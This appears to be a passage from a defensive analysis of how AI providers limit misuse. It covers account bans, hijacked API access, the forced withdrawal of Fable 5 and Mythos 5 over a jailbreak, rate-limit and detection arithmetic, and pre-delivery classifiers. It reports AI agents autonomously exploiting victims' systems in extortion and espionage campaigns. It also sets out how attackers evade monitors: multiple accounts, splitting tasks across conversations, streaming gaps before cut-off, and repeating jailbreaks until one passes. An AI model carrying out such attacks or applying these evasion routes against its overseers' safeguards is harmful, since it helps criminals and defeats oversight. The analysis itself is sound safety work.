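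The dates for the extortion campaign are approximate. Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Extortion Campaign Leveraging Its Claude Chatbot* places it in July, and Anthropic announced in late August that it had banned the accounts. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and that ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

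The criminal relied on the model at almost every stage. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude*, Claude searched for targets, collected passwords, analyzed victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The ban ended this help, so it may well have prevented attacks on other organizations. But the criminal's power over existing victims came from the stolen records, so the ban didn't change the position of a hospital that had received a ransom note in July.

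The espionage group depended on the model even more. It connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and let it run commands, exploit vulnerabilities and steal passwords, with a human stepping in only at a few key moments. Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. What set it apart was the software it had built around the model to link those techniques into one continuous operation. (They date the disruption to November 2025, which is when Anthropic made the campaign public.)

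An attack that relies on a hosted model for instructions at each step is about as vulnerable to losing access as an attack can be. Even so, the group still had any data and passwords it had stolen. The software around the model also remained on the group's own machines, and the group could try connecting it to a different model.

### Other accounts, stolen access and open models

A ban applies to an account, and the person behind it can open another one, so fast detection is much more useful when new accounts are hard to get. Suppose an attacker's accounts last seven days before the provider bans them, and each replacement takes a day to set up. The attacker then has access 88% of the time. If the provider detects misuse within a day, that falls to 50%. If identity checks also make each replacement take a week, it falls to 13%.

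Some attackers use other people's accounts. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026) reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that an attack tool treated the decoy as a real model to take over and sent it the tool's full instructions. The instructions told the model to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that generate cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

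Attackers who use a stolen model or access key stay anonymous, avoid bans on their own accounts and leave the owner to pay. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests during the monitoring period. Most came from people looking for models or trying out stolen keys, so the number indicates interest in stolen access rather than completed attacks.

Stolen access complicates the provider's response because the account used in the attack belongs to another victim. The provider can cancel the stolen key and issue a new one, but the attacker may have others.

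On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about AI-assisted attacks. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in them since September. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using software made for security testing, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." An API lets other programs use a model, and a reseller sells access to an account it controls.

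Providers can still revoke a reseller's access, but not access to an open model. A provider that identifies a reseller can cut off all its customers at once, though it may have trouble telling those customers apart beforehand if their requests arrive through the same account.

The NCSC's officials thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not fundamentally new. The agents exploited familiar weaknesses and were noisy enough for defenders to detect, although future tools might be quieter. The agency believed that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. That is encouraging for organizations that keep their software up to date, but many organizations take weeks to install even an urgent patch.

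Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that dozens of groups were handing more of their decisions to AI agents. Some used open models such as the Chinese-made DeepSeek. "These are older models, the safeguards are easy to overcome," Loui told a conference in November, according to Johnson. In one attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the operator named the target and asked for a way in, without explaining how to find one. The agent found and exploited a vulnerability in about 90 minutes.

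An attacker who switches to an open model can still lose some capability. In an independent evaluation described by Lawfare, Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5, was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. In early 2026, then, a ban from a leading model could still have made the hardest parts of an attack more difficult. It would have mattered less to someone who only needed to exploit a well-known weakness.

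None of this shows how many banned users switch to another model. The attackers the NCSC observed may have chosen open models from the start because those models were cheaper or unmonitored. There is strong evidence that substitutes exist and work, but much weaker evidence on how often bans drive people to them.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to revoke access on a far larger scale. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to approved partners, mainly for defending computer systems.

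| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | The public (Fable 5) and approved partners (Mythos 5) |
| June 12 | The US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access | Nobody |
| June 26 | The government approves a partial return of Mythos 5 | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| June 30 | The government lifts its controls | Still only those organizations |
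| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public, with Mythos 5 still limited to approved organizations |

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so within hours it cut off access for everyone, though customers could still use its other models.

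The government's reason was the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. As *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes it, a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated the jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the order as a reluctant last resort.

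Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. In its statement that Friday, the company complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It described the jailbreak as asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It objected to withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and thought that applying the same standard generally would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

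By June 30, Anthropic had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and it now acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. But Anthropic then tested less capable models, and several of them, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, found the vulnerabilities too. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

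If those tests are right, the withdrawal did little to keep the reported results away from attackers. A user who lost Fable 5 on June 12 could have opened Opus 4.8 in the same app that evening and gotten the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could check it.

The tests covered only what was in Amazon's report, so they could not rule out that someone would develop the technique into a way of getting help that only Fable 5 could give. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior, although thousands of hours of testing before the launch had not produced one. The government could reasonably have worried about this three days after the release, but its case would have been stronger if it had published evidence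 that the danger was close.

The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days. During that time nobody could use the reported technique on it or look for a better one, and Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the technique before the model returned. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company also agreed to give federal officials early access to future models. The withdrawal may have sped up these changes, but the company could have trained a classifier while the model was still running.

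The withdrawal also cut off defenders. Allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems, according to Just Security, and they lost access along with everyone else. The partial return on June 26 helped only American organizations.

The order stopped new queries but could not affect the outputs users had received between June 9 and June 12. If Sacks was right about the cyber weapon, anyone who had found the same jailbreak by Friday afternoon still had whatever it produced. Anthropic had not heard of any concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This is weak reassurance, because three days is little time for someone to obtain and use an exploit, and for the victim to discover the attack and trace it to Fable 5.

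No public account traces what happened to those early outputs. Anthropic was well placed to investigate, because its new retention rule took effect on the day of the release. The records from the first three days would have been available until at least July 9, more than a week after the model came back, and the company could have searched them for the technique in Amazon's report. Counting the accounts that had used the technique would have shown whether the order came before or after the jailbreak spread.

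Defenders also kept the outputs they had already received. A bank that had used Mythos 5 to list the flaws in its own software could keep fixing them throughout the suspension.

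## How rate limits bound what leaves before detection

Adrian obtained three programs in the week before his ban. If his account had allowed only one program every two weeks, he would have had just the first when the reviewer closed the account, but that was the one he used against the dental practice.

A rate limit caps how much output an account can get in a given time. How much it helps depends on how the provider finds misuse and how many outputs the user needs.

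### The token bucket

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company enforces its limits with a common method called a token bucket. Imagine a bucket that holds at most *B* credits. Each output uses up one credit, and the provider adds *r* credits a day until the bucket is full. A user with an empty bucket has to wait. (Engineers call the credits tokens, but that is also the word for the short pieces of text that language models read and write.)

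An account starts any period of *T* days with at most *B* credits and receives at most *rT* more, so it can get at most *B* + *rT* outputs in that time. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997) gives the same bound for data crossing a network. With *B* = 10 and *r* = 5, an account can get no more than 45 outputs in a week, even if the provider's monitoring fails completely.

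The limits that companies set for ordinary business use are much too high to contain a leak of exploits. Anthropic's lowest standard limits for Fable 5.2 allow 4,000 requests and 100,000 output tokens a minute. If an exploit were 2,000 tokens long, one account could receive 50 a minute, or 72,000 a day. The lowest monthly spending cap, $500, might stop the user sooner, but at 10 cents an exploit, the user would reach it only after 5,000 exploits, or 100 minutes.

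Anthropic says its rate limits are partly meant to prevent misuse, and it may start new customers on lower limits. But a limit that kept exploits to a handful a day would have to apply to a much narrower class of requests than these limits do. The examples below assume a provider has such a limit, set at either 40 or 5 harmful answers a day.

### Exposure before and after the first flag

Suppose monitoring software flags each harmful answer with probability *p*, independently of the others, after the user has received it. On average, the user obtains 1/*p* harmful answers up to and including the first one flagged. The ban follows *d* days later, and in that time a user working at the rate limit of *r* answers per day obtains *rd* more. The expected total is therefore 1/*p* + *rd* harmful answers.

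With *p* = 0.05 and a delay of two days, the user obtains 20 answers by the first flag. A limit of 40 a day then allows 80 more during the delay, for a total of 100. A limit of 5 a day allows only 10 more, for a total of 30. The user still gets the first 20 answers under the lower limit, but collecting them takes four days instead of half a day.

| Harmful answers allowed per day | Chance of flagging each one | Delay before the ban | Expected exposure |
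|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 2 days | 100 |
| 5 | 5% | 2 days | 30 |
| 40 | 50% | 2 days | 82 |
| 40 | 5% | 1 hour | 22 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 hour | 2 |

At 40 answers a day, making the monitoring ten times as sensitive reduces exposure by only 18%, because most of the answers go out while the flag is waiting for a reviewer. Shortening that delay works much better. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests pausing users who have many requests awaiting human review, which would reduce the delay to almost nothing. A provider that is unwilling to pause users because of a flag alone can get part of the same benefit by lowering the rate limit.

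The formula has two weaknesses. A user can use saved credits during the delay to get as many as *B* additional answers. More seriously, the chances of a flag are not independent, because someone who finds a good disguise for one request can reuse it for the next. Suppose monitoring flags 9% of harmful answers for half of all attackers and 1% for the other half. The average flag rate is still 5%, but the average number of answers up to the first flag is about 56 instead of 20.

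Recent monitoring has done far better than 5% in tests. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as the model writes. It detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks in a test set of recorded agent sessions, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions.

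If every harmful answer had a 93.1% chance of triggering a flag, a user would obtain about 1.1 harmful answers on average, up to and including the first one flagged. With a two-day delay after the flag and a limit of 40 answers a day, the total would rise to about 81. The test examples came from automated attacks and data vendors, so a patient attacker who looks for harmful answers the classifier misses may obtain more than these estimates.

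### When detection depends on time

The timing of reports from victims or outside researchers depends little on how many answers the user has received. If such a report has a chance *λ* of arriving each day, the average wait is 1/*λ* days, and a user working at the rate limit obtains about *r*(1/*λ* + *d*) harmful answers before the ban.

If *λ* is 10% and the delay is again two days, the user has 12 days on average. That is enough for 480 answers at 40 a day or 60 answers at 5 a day. In this case, cutting the limit to one-eighth cuts the whole exposure to one-eighth.

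O'Brien and colleagues imagined a company that raises its hourly limit on prompts because customers want to run AI agents without interruption. Attackers then use such agents in a campaign to destabilize a small country, and the company learns of it from investigative journalists. It restores the old limit while it spends several months identifying the attackers.

Real providers have both kinds of detection. If a user obtains *r* harmful answers a day, the daily rate of detection is roughly *rp* + *λ*, and the expected exposure is about *r*/(*rp* + *λ*) + *rd*. With the same numbers as before, this gives 99 answers at 40 a day and 24 at 5 a day. Outside reports hardly matter for the faster user, because monitoring flags them within about half a day. For the slower user, outside reports cut the average time to detection from four days to about three.

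A limit can also slow the search for a jailbreak if refused requests count toward it. A user who must try 300 versions of a prompt to have a good chance of getting one past the safeguards would need about a week at 40 requests a day, but 60 days at 5 a day. During those 60 days, the provider might notice the refusals or fix the weakness.

### How many outputs the harm requires

Average exposure can be misleading, because 30 harmful answers may be useless to someone who needs 50 and more than enough for someone who needs one. Suppose a project requires *m* outputs, each output independently has probability *p* of triggering a flag, and the provider bans the user immediately after the first flag. The user gets all *m* outputs if none of the first *m* − 1 triggers a flag, because a flag on the last one comes after the user already has it. The probability of this is (1 − *p*)^(*m* − 1).

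If the ban is delayed, the user can collect another *rd* outputs first, so the exponent falls to *m* − 1 − *rd*. Once *rd* is at least *m* − 1, the user is certain to finish. The table uses *p* = 0.05.

| Outputs needed | Immediate ban | Two-day delay, 5 a day | Two-day delay, 40 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 38% | 63% | 100% |
| 50 | 8% | 14% | 100% |
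| 100 | 0.6% | 1% | 38% |

For a project that needs 50 outputs, the lower limit works almost as well as an immediate ban, while the higher limit lets every user finish. A rate limit can therefore make a great difference to a long project, but it cannot stop a project that needs only one answer unless the provider sets the limit at zero.

Redwood Research used this arithmetic in its plan for preventing bioterrorism. It assumed that a group without top experts would need at least hundreds of answers from a model, and possibly thousands. Even if the group needed only 100 and monitoring had just a 5% chance of catching each request, the provider would have a 99.4% chance of catching the group before it finished.

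That is reassuring about one group but less so about many. If 200 groups tried, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. Redwood recommended that a provider watch for signs of this many attempts. If the FBI ever had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the provider's models, Redwood said the provider should shut down the service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

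Redwood also acknowledged that a few very good answers, somewhere between 1 and 30, might be enough. If a user needed 30, they would have a 23% chance of getting all of them even with an immediate ban. Redwood doubted that so little help would matter much in biology, but said the disagreement might depend on this point.

Redwood expected AI to make cybercrime more dangerous by making labor cheaper, and thought a provider might keep damages below $100 million by limiting harmful requests to 100,000. This assumption was sensible when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were the leading models. It is less convincing now that Xiao and colleagues have used a model to write a working exploit for part of a browser in under an hour. An attacker may need only one exploit, because it can be used against many victims.

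*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) starts from the single-answer case. The attacker may send any number of requests, wins if the monitor misses the first harmful answer, and loses if the monitor flags it. This rule is reasonable when a flag stops the delivery or exposes the attacker to prosecution, but if a flag leads only to a ban, the attacker still has the answer.

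To steal a model's weights, a thief needs to copy nearly all of a very large file, whereas an exploit can fit in a single reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends restricting all the data that leaves the servers, so that copying on this scale becomes difficult or easy to notice. At one gigabyte a day, a one-terabyte file would take nearly three years to get out.

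### Users with several accounts

All of these limits apply to accounts, and one person may have several. With *n* accounts, the bound becomes *n*(*B* + *rT*). Using several accounts weakens detection even more. A user who needs 50 outputs has an 8% chance of getting them all from one account if detection triggers an immediate ban. If the same user opens 50 accounts and asks each for one output, the chance is 100%, because every ban comes after the account has delivered its output. The provider can prevent this only by recognizing that the accounts belong to the same user.

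Identity checks on new accounts are most useful when combined with low rate limits. Suppose a user needs 500 outputs and opens a new account after each ban. If each output has a 5% chance of being flagged and the ban follows two days after the flag, an account limited to 40 outputs a day yields about 100, so the user needs five accounts. At a limit of 5 a day, an account yields about 30, so the user needs 17. If the checks make each replacement take a week, the user waits a total of 4 weeks under the higher limit and 16 under the lower one.

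Redwood Research suggested asking for a passport before giving anyone access to a model with advanced knowledge of biology. This would make second accounts hard to open and allow the authorities to prosecute the account holder. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes relying on research institutions, which already know their scientists, and imposing consequences for misuse or careless supervision. Neither helps much if an attacker takes over the account of someone who has passed the checks.

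Even within one account, a user can hide a project by dividing it into harmless-looking tasks and giving each to the model in a fresh conversation. Each answer may then have almost no chance of being flagged, however many the user collects. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested a detector for this problem. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. The detector then records which components the model has produced for a user across all conversations, and flags the user when the collection is complete enough.

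In 336 test scenarios, this method caught 75.0% of the attacks, while an older detector that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6%. The older detector's flags were correct 96.2% of the time, and the new detector's were almost as accurate. Adding harmless conversations did not help attackers much, because those conversations could not remove a component from the record.

With a detector like this, the chance of a flag rises as the user collects more, so a constant *p* is too high for a beginner and too low for someone who has nearly finished. Isak and Dressman studied only two kinds of harm, and their method can recognize only attacks that experts have described in advance. They also assumed that each attacker used only one account. They suggested that future detectors could link accounts through payment methods, devices or internet addresses, which are harder to replace than a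 username.

### Long outputs and dangerous outputs

A limit on the number of requests works poorly for AI agents, because an agent may work for hours on one instruction. The simplest remedy is to make longer outputs use up more of the limit. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter in a university textbook, gives the general rule that an item of size *S* needs *S* credits. Anthropic already does something similar by limiting output tokens per minute as well as the number of requests.

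The length of the final answer can still be a poor guide to how much help the user received. An exploit may be a page long, but an agent may have written hundreds of pages of reasoning and run many tests to produce it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends token budgets, quotas on an agent's tool use, time limits, and automatic cut-offs. It mainly addresses attackers who overload a system or run up its owner's bill, but the same measures would restrict an agent looking for a way into someone's network.

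A provider could also make dangerous outputs use up more of an account's rate limit. Suppose an account receives 100 credits a day and can hold at most 100. An ordinary programming question uses one credit, while code that might be an exploit uses 20. Most programmers would never notice the limit, but someone collecting exploits could get only five a day once the initial credits were gone. If an exploit for an unpatched vulnerability used 200 credits, the account could never hold enough to get one, so the limit would amount to a refusal.

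Weighted limits are difficult to apply because the provider has to judge how dangerous an output is before delivering it. A provider with a perfect classifier could block the worst outputs and would have little need for a limit. Weighted limits are most useful for requests that could be either an attack or legitimate testing, where blocking everyone would be excessive. An attacker's well-disguised request will still get the ordinary weight. Redwood's version avoids judging each request by putting advanced biology in a separate service that costs, for example, five times as much, so that people use it only when they need to.

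### Honest users who need a lot

The users most hindered by a strict rate limit are often those whose work protects other people. For example, a security company might need exploits to test 200 of a client's systems. At a limit of 5 exploits a day, this would take 40 days, and the client would be vulnerable in the meantime.

Heavy users also trigger more false alarms. If a monitor flags 5% of harmless sessions, independently of one another, someone with 100 harmless sessions has a 99.4% chance of at least one flag, the same as the chance of catching the bioterrorists in Redwood's example. Redwood assumed a much lower false-alarm rate of 0.1% per request, but even at that rate, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag.

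A provider therefore can't ban everyone at the first flag. People need to review the flags, and a rate limit is valuable because it restricts how much a user can obtain during the review. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which is about customers who try to copy a model through its answers, also recommends human review and a clear way to appeal, and warns that false alarms can disrupt honest users, especially businesses.

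One solution is to exempt some customers. In one case imagined by O'Brien and colleagues, emergency services and energy companies on an approved list kept their higher limits. But an exempt account is more valuable to a thief. In another of their cases, a company considers leaving a dangerous model available to approved customers, then removes it for everyone because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

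A provider can also raise limits gradually as a customer builds up a history of use, as Anthropic does, but a patient attacker can qualify for higher limits by asking harmless questions for a few months. Anthropic also restricts how fast a customer's use of a model can grow beyond its recent peak. This restriction has other purposes, but it could slow down a thief who took over a little-used account and immediately tried to use it heavily.

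### A safety case based on attackers' time

The formulas above count outputs, but *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures an attacker's time. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The paper's example is for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and must work on the project for more than two weeks to have any chance of success.

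The developer first hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each red-teamer gets the model to fulfill and how long it takes. Closing the red-teamers' accounts would interrupt the test, so instead of banning them, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer bases the penalty on that time. Experts adjust this figure for illegal methods the team can't try, such as buying a stolen identity.

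Suppose a red-teamer fulfills 20 requests in 10 hours and would have received three bans. If replacing each account takes 15 hours, the bans add 45 hours, for a total of 55. The bans account for more than 80% of that time, but they don't recall any answers already delivered.

Four equations estimate risk from these times. In them, *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of the time people are willing to spend. The chance of success after time *t* is *s*(*t*), which has three versions: no AI assistant (none), an assistant without safeguards (pre) and an assistant with safeguards (post). A novice using an assistant without safeguards makes *Q* requests a day, and *E*(*k*) is the extra time needed to get *k* requests past the safeguards.

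| Equation | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *U* = *R*(post) − *R*(none) | The risk that the safeguarded assistant adds |
| 2 | *R*(none) = *aD* ∫ *s*(none, *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* | The yearly risk with no assistant |
| 3 | *R*(post) = *aD* ∫ *s*(post, *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* | The yearly risk with the safeguarded assistant |
| 4 | *s*(post, *k*/*Q* + *E*(*k*)) = *s*(pre, *k*/*Q*) | The delay that the safeguards cause |

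The fourth equation contains the main idea, which is that safeguards make answers take longer to get but don't change what a novice can achieve with *k* of them. Suppose an unprotected assistant answers three requests a day, and getting past the safeguards adds two-thirds of a day per request. A novice then needs 90 days instead of 30 to collect 90 answers, and many people give up before that.

The following invented figures show how the equations fit together. Half of the novices spend 30 days on their attempt and half spend 90.

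| Time spent | Success with no assistant | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 90 days | 3% | 12% | 4% |
| Average | 2% | 8% | 2.5% |

The 4% in the last column matches the unprotected figure for 30 days because the safeguards have tripled the time required. With ten attempts a year and damage of $100 million for each success, the yearly risk is $20 million without an assistant and $25 million with a safeguarded assistant, so the assistant adds $5 million a year. Without safeguards, it would add $60 million.

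The second equation appears to be misprinted in the original paper. It uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, although Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for the case with no AI and say this step estimates the risk without the assistant. As printed, it would put the risk with no assistant at $80 million in this example. The safeguarded assistant would then seem to reduce risk by $55 million a year, and almost any safeguard would pass. The table above gives the formula they evidently intended.

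In this model, a rate limit could slow an attacker in two ways. The experts in the imaginary case judge that a novice would not benefit from more than three answered requests a day, because the rest of the work takes time, so a limit of one answer a day would slow the novice down but a limit of five would not. If failed attempts also count towards the limit, it increases *E*(*k*) by making jailbreaks slower to find. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of finding a widely applicable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between leading models, so an attacker who can choose a provider may face much less delay than a test of one model suggests.

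Safeguards can also fail after a model's release. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer keeps testing and fixes the problem, or restricts access, within one month of learning that the risk is heading above an agreed threshold. They call the month an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real developer would need. To check whether it was short enough, they simulated a jailbreak suddenly appearing and defeating all the safeguards. The risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices who had just gained full access still had a long project to complete.

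With those settings, a developer that responds in one month has two months to spare. But a novice who gets three useful answers a day can collect 90 in that month, close to the 100 in Redwood's example, and will keep them after the developer restricts access. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much work remains once someone has the answers.

It also depends on having a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies, and all 12 received less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. A company with a policy like that could estimate its risk with the four equations and still not know whether the result was too high.

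Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They acknowledge that this kind of safety case is difficult to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, a one-month response would be too slow, and they leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem.

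## Controls that act before an output is delivered

When a single answer can do serious harm, a ban or a rate limit comes too late, so the provider has to stop that answer from reaching the user. Methods for doing this differ mainly in what information the provider uses and how early it must decide.

| Control | What the decision relies on | When it acts | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
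| Refusal training | The conversation | As the model answers | The user tells a convincing lie |
| Input classifier | The request | Before the model answers | The request looks harmless |
| Output classifier | The answer so far | While the model writes | Part of the answer has already gone out |
| Holding for review | The whole answer | Before delivery | Review is too slow for most requests |
| Vetted access | The user's identity and employer | Before the user can ask | A trusted user, or a thief with their account, misuses it |
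| Staged release | The experience of early users | Before most people have the model | Defenders don't use the extra time |
| Withholding | The finished result | Before anyone outside sees it | Somebody else finds it, or it leaks |

### Refusal training

Developers train models to decline harmful requests. This training affects only when the model uses dangerous knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself in place. Some researchers have tried to remove it, but Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that many of their methods only hide it. A method that worked would also take the knowledge away from people with a good reason to want it, such as vaccine researchers.

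Selective refusal depends on judging who is asking and why, and nearly all the evidence for that comes from the user. Adrian was lying when he said he was testing his employer's network, but an honest tester would have typed the same sentence. Adrian could also have left out his purpose and asked a series of ordinary technical questions.

Newer models aren't necessarily harder to fool. In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model. Their *System Card* (2026) reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5.

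### Input and output classifiers

A separate classifier may catch an attack even when the prompt persuades the model to help. An input classifier reads the request before the model starts writing, so it has to predict what the answer will contain. An output classifier reads the answer itself, which is harder to disguise because the attacker needs it to be useful. But providers often choose small classifiers to avoid delays, and Wybitul warns that a large model may be able to interpret a disguised request that a small classifier cannot.

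Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public test of an early pair of input and output classifiers. Participants tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four needed an average of about 50 hours, and none took less than about 33.

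The classifiers also made the answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, the answers people extracted contained fewer of the expected details than an unprotected model's answers, probably in part because participants moved on once an answer was good enough to pass.

Anthropic expected a would-be weapon maker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it was most interested in the four people who answered everything. For a threat that needs only one answer, 339 is the more relevant number. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker where a little guidance would be enough. It also warned that the classifiers it later used were smaller than those in the test and might be easier to bypass.

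### Answers that arrive in pieces

Chatbots usually stream an answer, sending each word as the model writes it. An output classifier can therefore identify harmful text correctly but too late to keep it from reaching the user.

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, and a classifier checks the text after every 100 tokens, taking one second per check. If a harmful passage begins at token 301, the next check starts at token 400, and the user has received 450 tokens, the last 150 of them harmful, by the time the provider cuts off the answer. If the classifier doesn't flag the passage until the following check, the user receives 250 harmful tokens.

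Stopping a 2,000-token exploit after 150 tokens may leave the user with nothing useful. But if the dangerous part is the name of a vulnerability that most offices have neglected, it fits in one sentence and may reach the user before the output is stopped. Removing the text from the screen afterwards doesn't help if the user's software has already saved it.

The provider can avoid this by delaying the text slightly. In this example, a three-second delay would let the classifier catch the passage at the first check, before the user saw any of it. But some answers become recognizably harmful only near the end, and the only way to be sure of catching those is to hold the whole answer until the classifier has checked it. A 2,000-token answer takes 40 seconds to write, so the user would wait at least that long before seeing any text.

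AI agents have the same problem with actions. If an agent has already run a command on someone's server, blocking its next command doesn't undo the first.

### Holding an answer for review

Holding an answer also allows a more careful check. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, classifiers that examine conversations afterwards can outperform real-time ones because they can take longer and use more computing power. A provider that held an answer could run the slower classifier before delivery, or ask a person to read it. If Adrian's provider had held his answers after Thursday's warning, his third program would have been in a queue on Saturday.

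Human review is practical only for a small number of answers. If a provider held 10,000 answers a day for review and each took six minutes, it would need 125 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Many users would also give up before their answers arrived.

Wybitul suggests delivering borderline answers immediately, keeping extra records and reviewing them later. This is much more convenient, but the review comes too late to stop the answer and can only inform a ban or a warning.

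Anthropic uses a compromise that needs no human reviewer. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes a two-stage filter for Fable 5. The first stage screens the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a separate classifier examines what the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 5% of traffic, the provider can use 20 times as much computing power on each flagged request as it could if the second classifier examined every request. The weakness is that anything the first stage misses never reaches the second classifier.

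### Fable 5's cybersecurity filters

Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so most of the difference in what users can get from them comes from the filters. Anthropic divides requests about cybersecurity into four categories. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders might want the answer.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
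| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Block it until there are better ways to limit it to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, managing patches, analyzing malware | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

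Adrian's request belongs in the second category. Fable 5's filters should have blocked it even from an honest tester, so lying should have given him no advantage.

The blocking in the third row comes from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that only requests that looked very clearly safe got through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also makes minor jailbreaks less useful, because a trick that slightly shifts the classifier's judgment may unlock only the requests in the margin, most of which were harmless.

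When a classifier blocked a request, Fable 5 usually passed it to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and told the user. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities.

The fallback limits capability gain but doesn't guarantee a harmless answer. As CyberScoop pointed out, Opus 4.8 has impressive cybersecurity skills of its own, even if other models can match them.

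Before the launch, an outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defenses, some of which used publicly known jailbreaks from a set of 30. The model complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief early test. These results suggest that the filters stopped casual attackers and slowed skilled ones.

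The jailbreak that led to the model's withdrawal in June 2026 was much narrower. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and it expected the few answers that got through to lack the detail an attacker would need. That rate is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks other techniques. Even with this one, an attacker could keep trying until an attempt got through.

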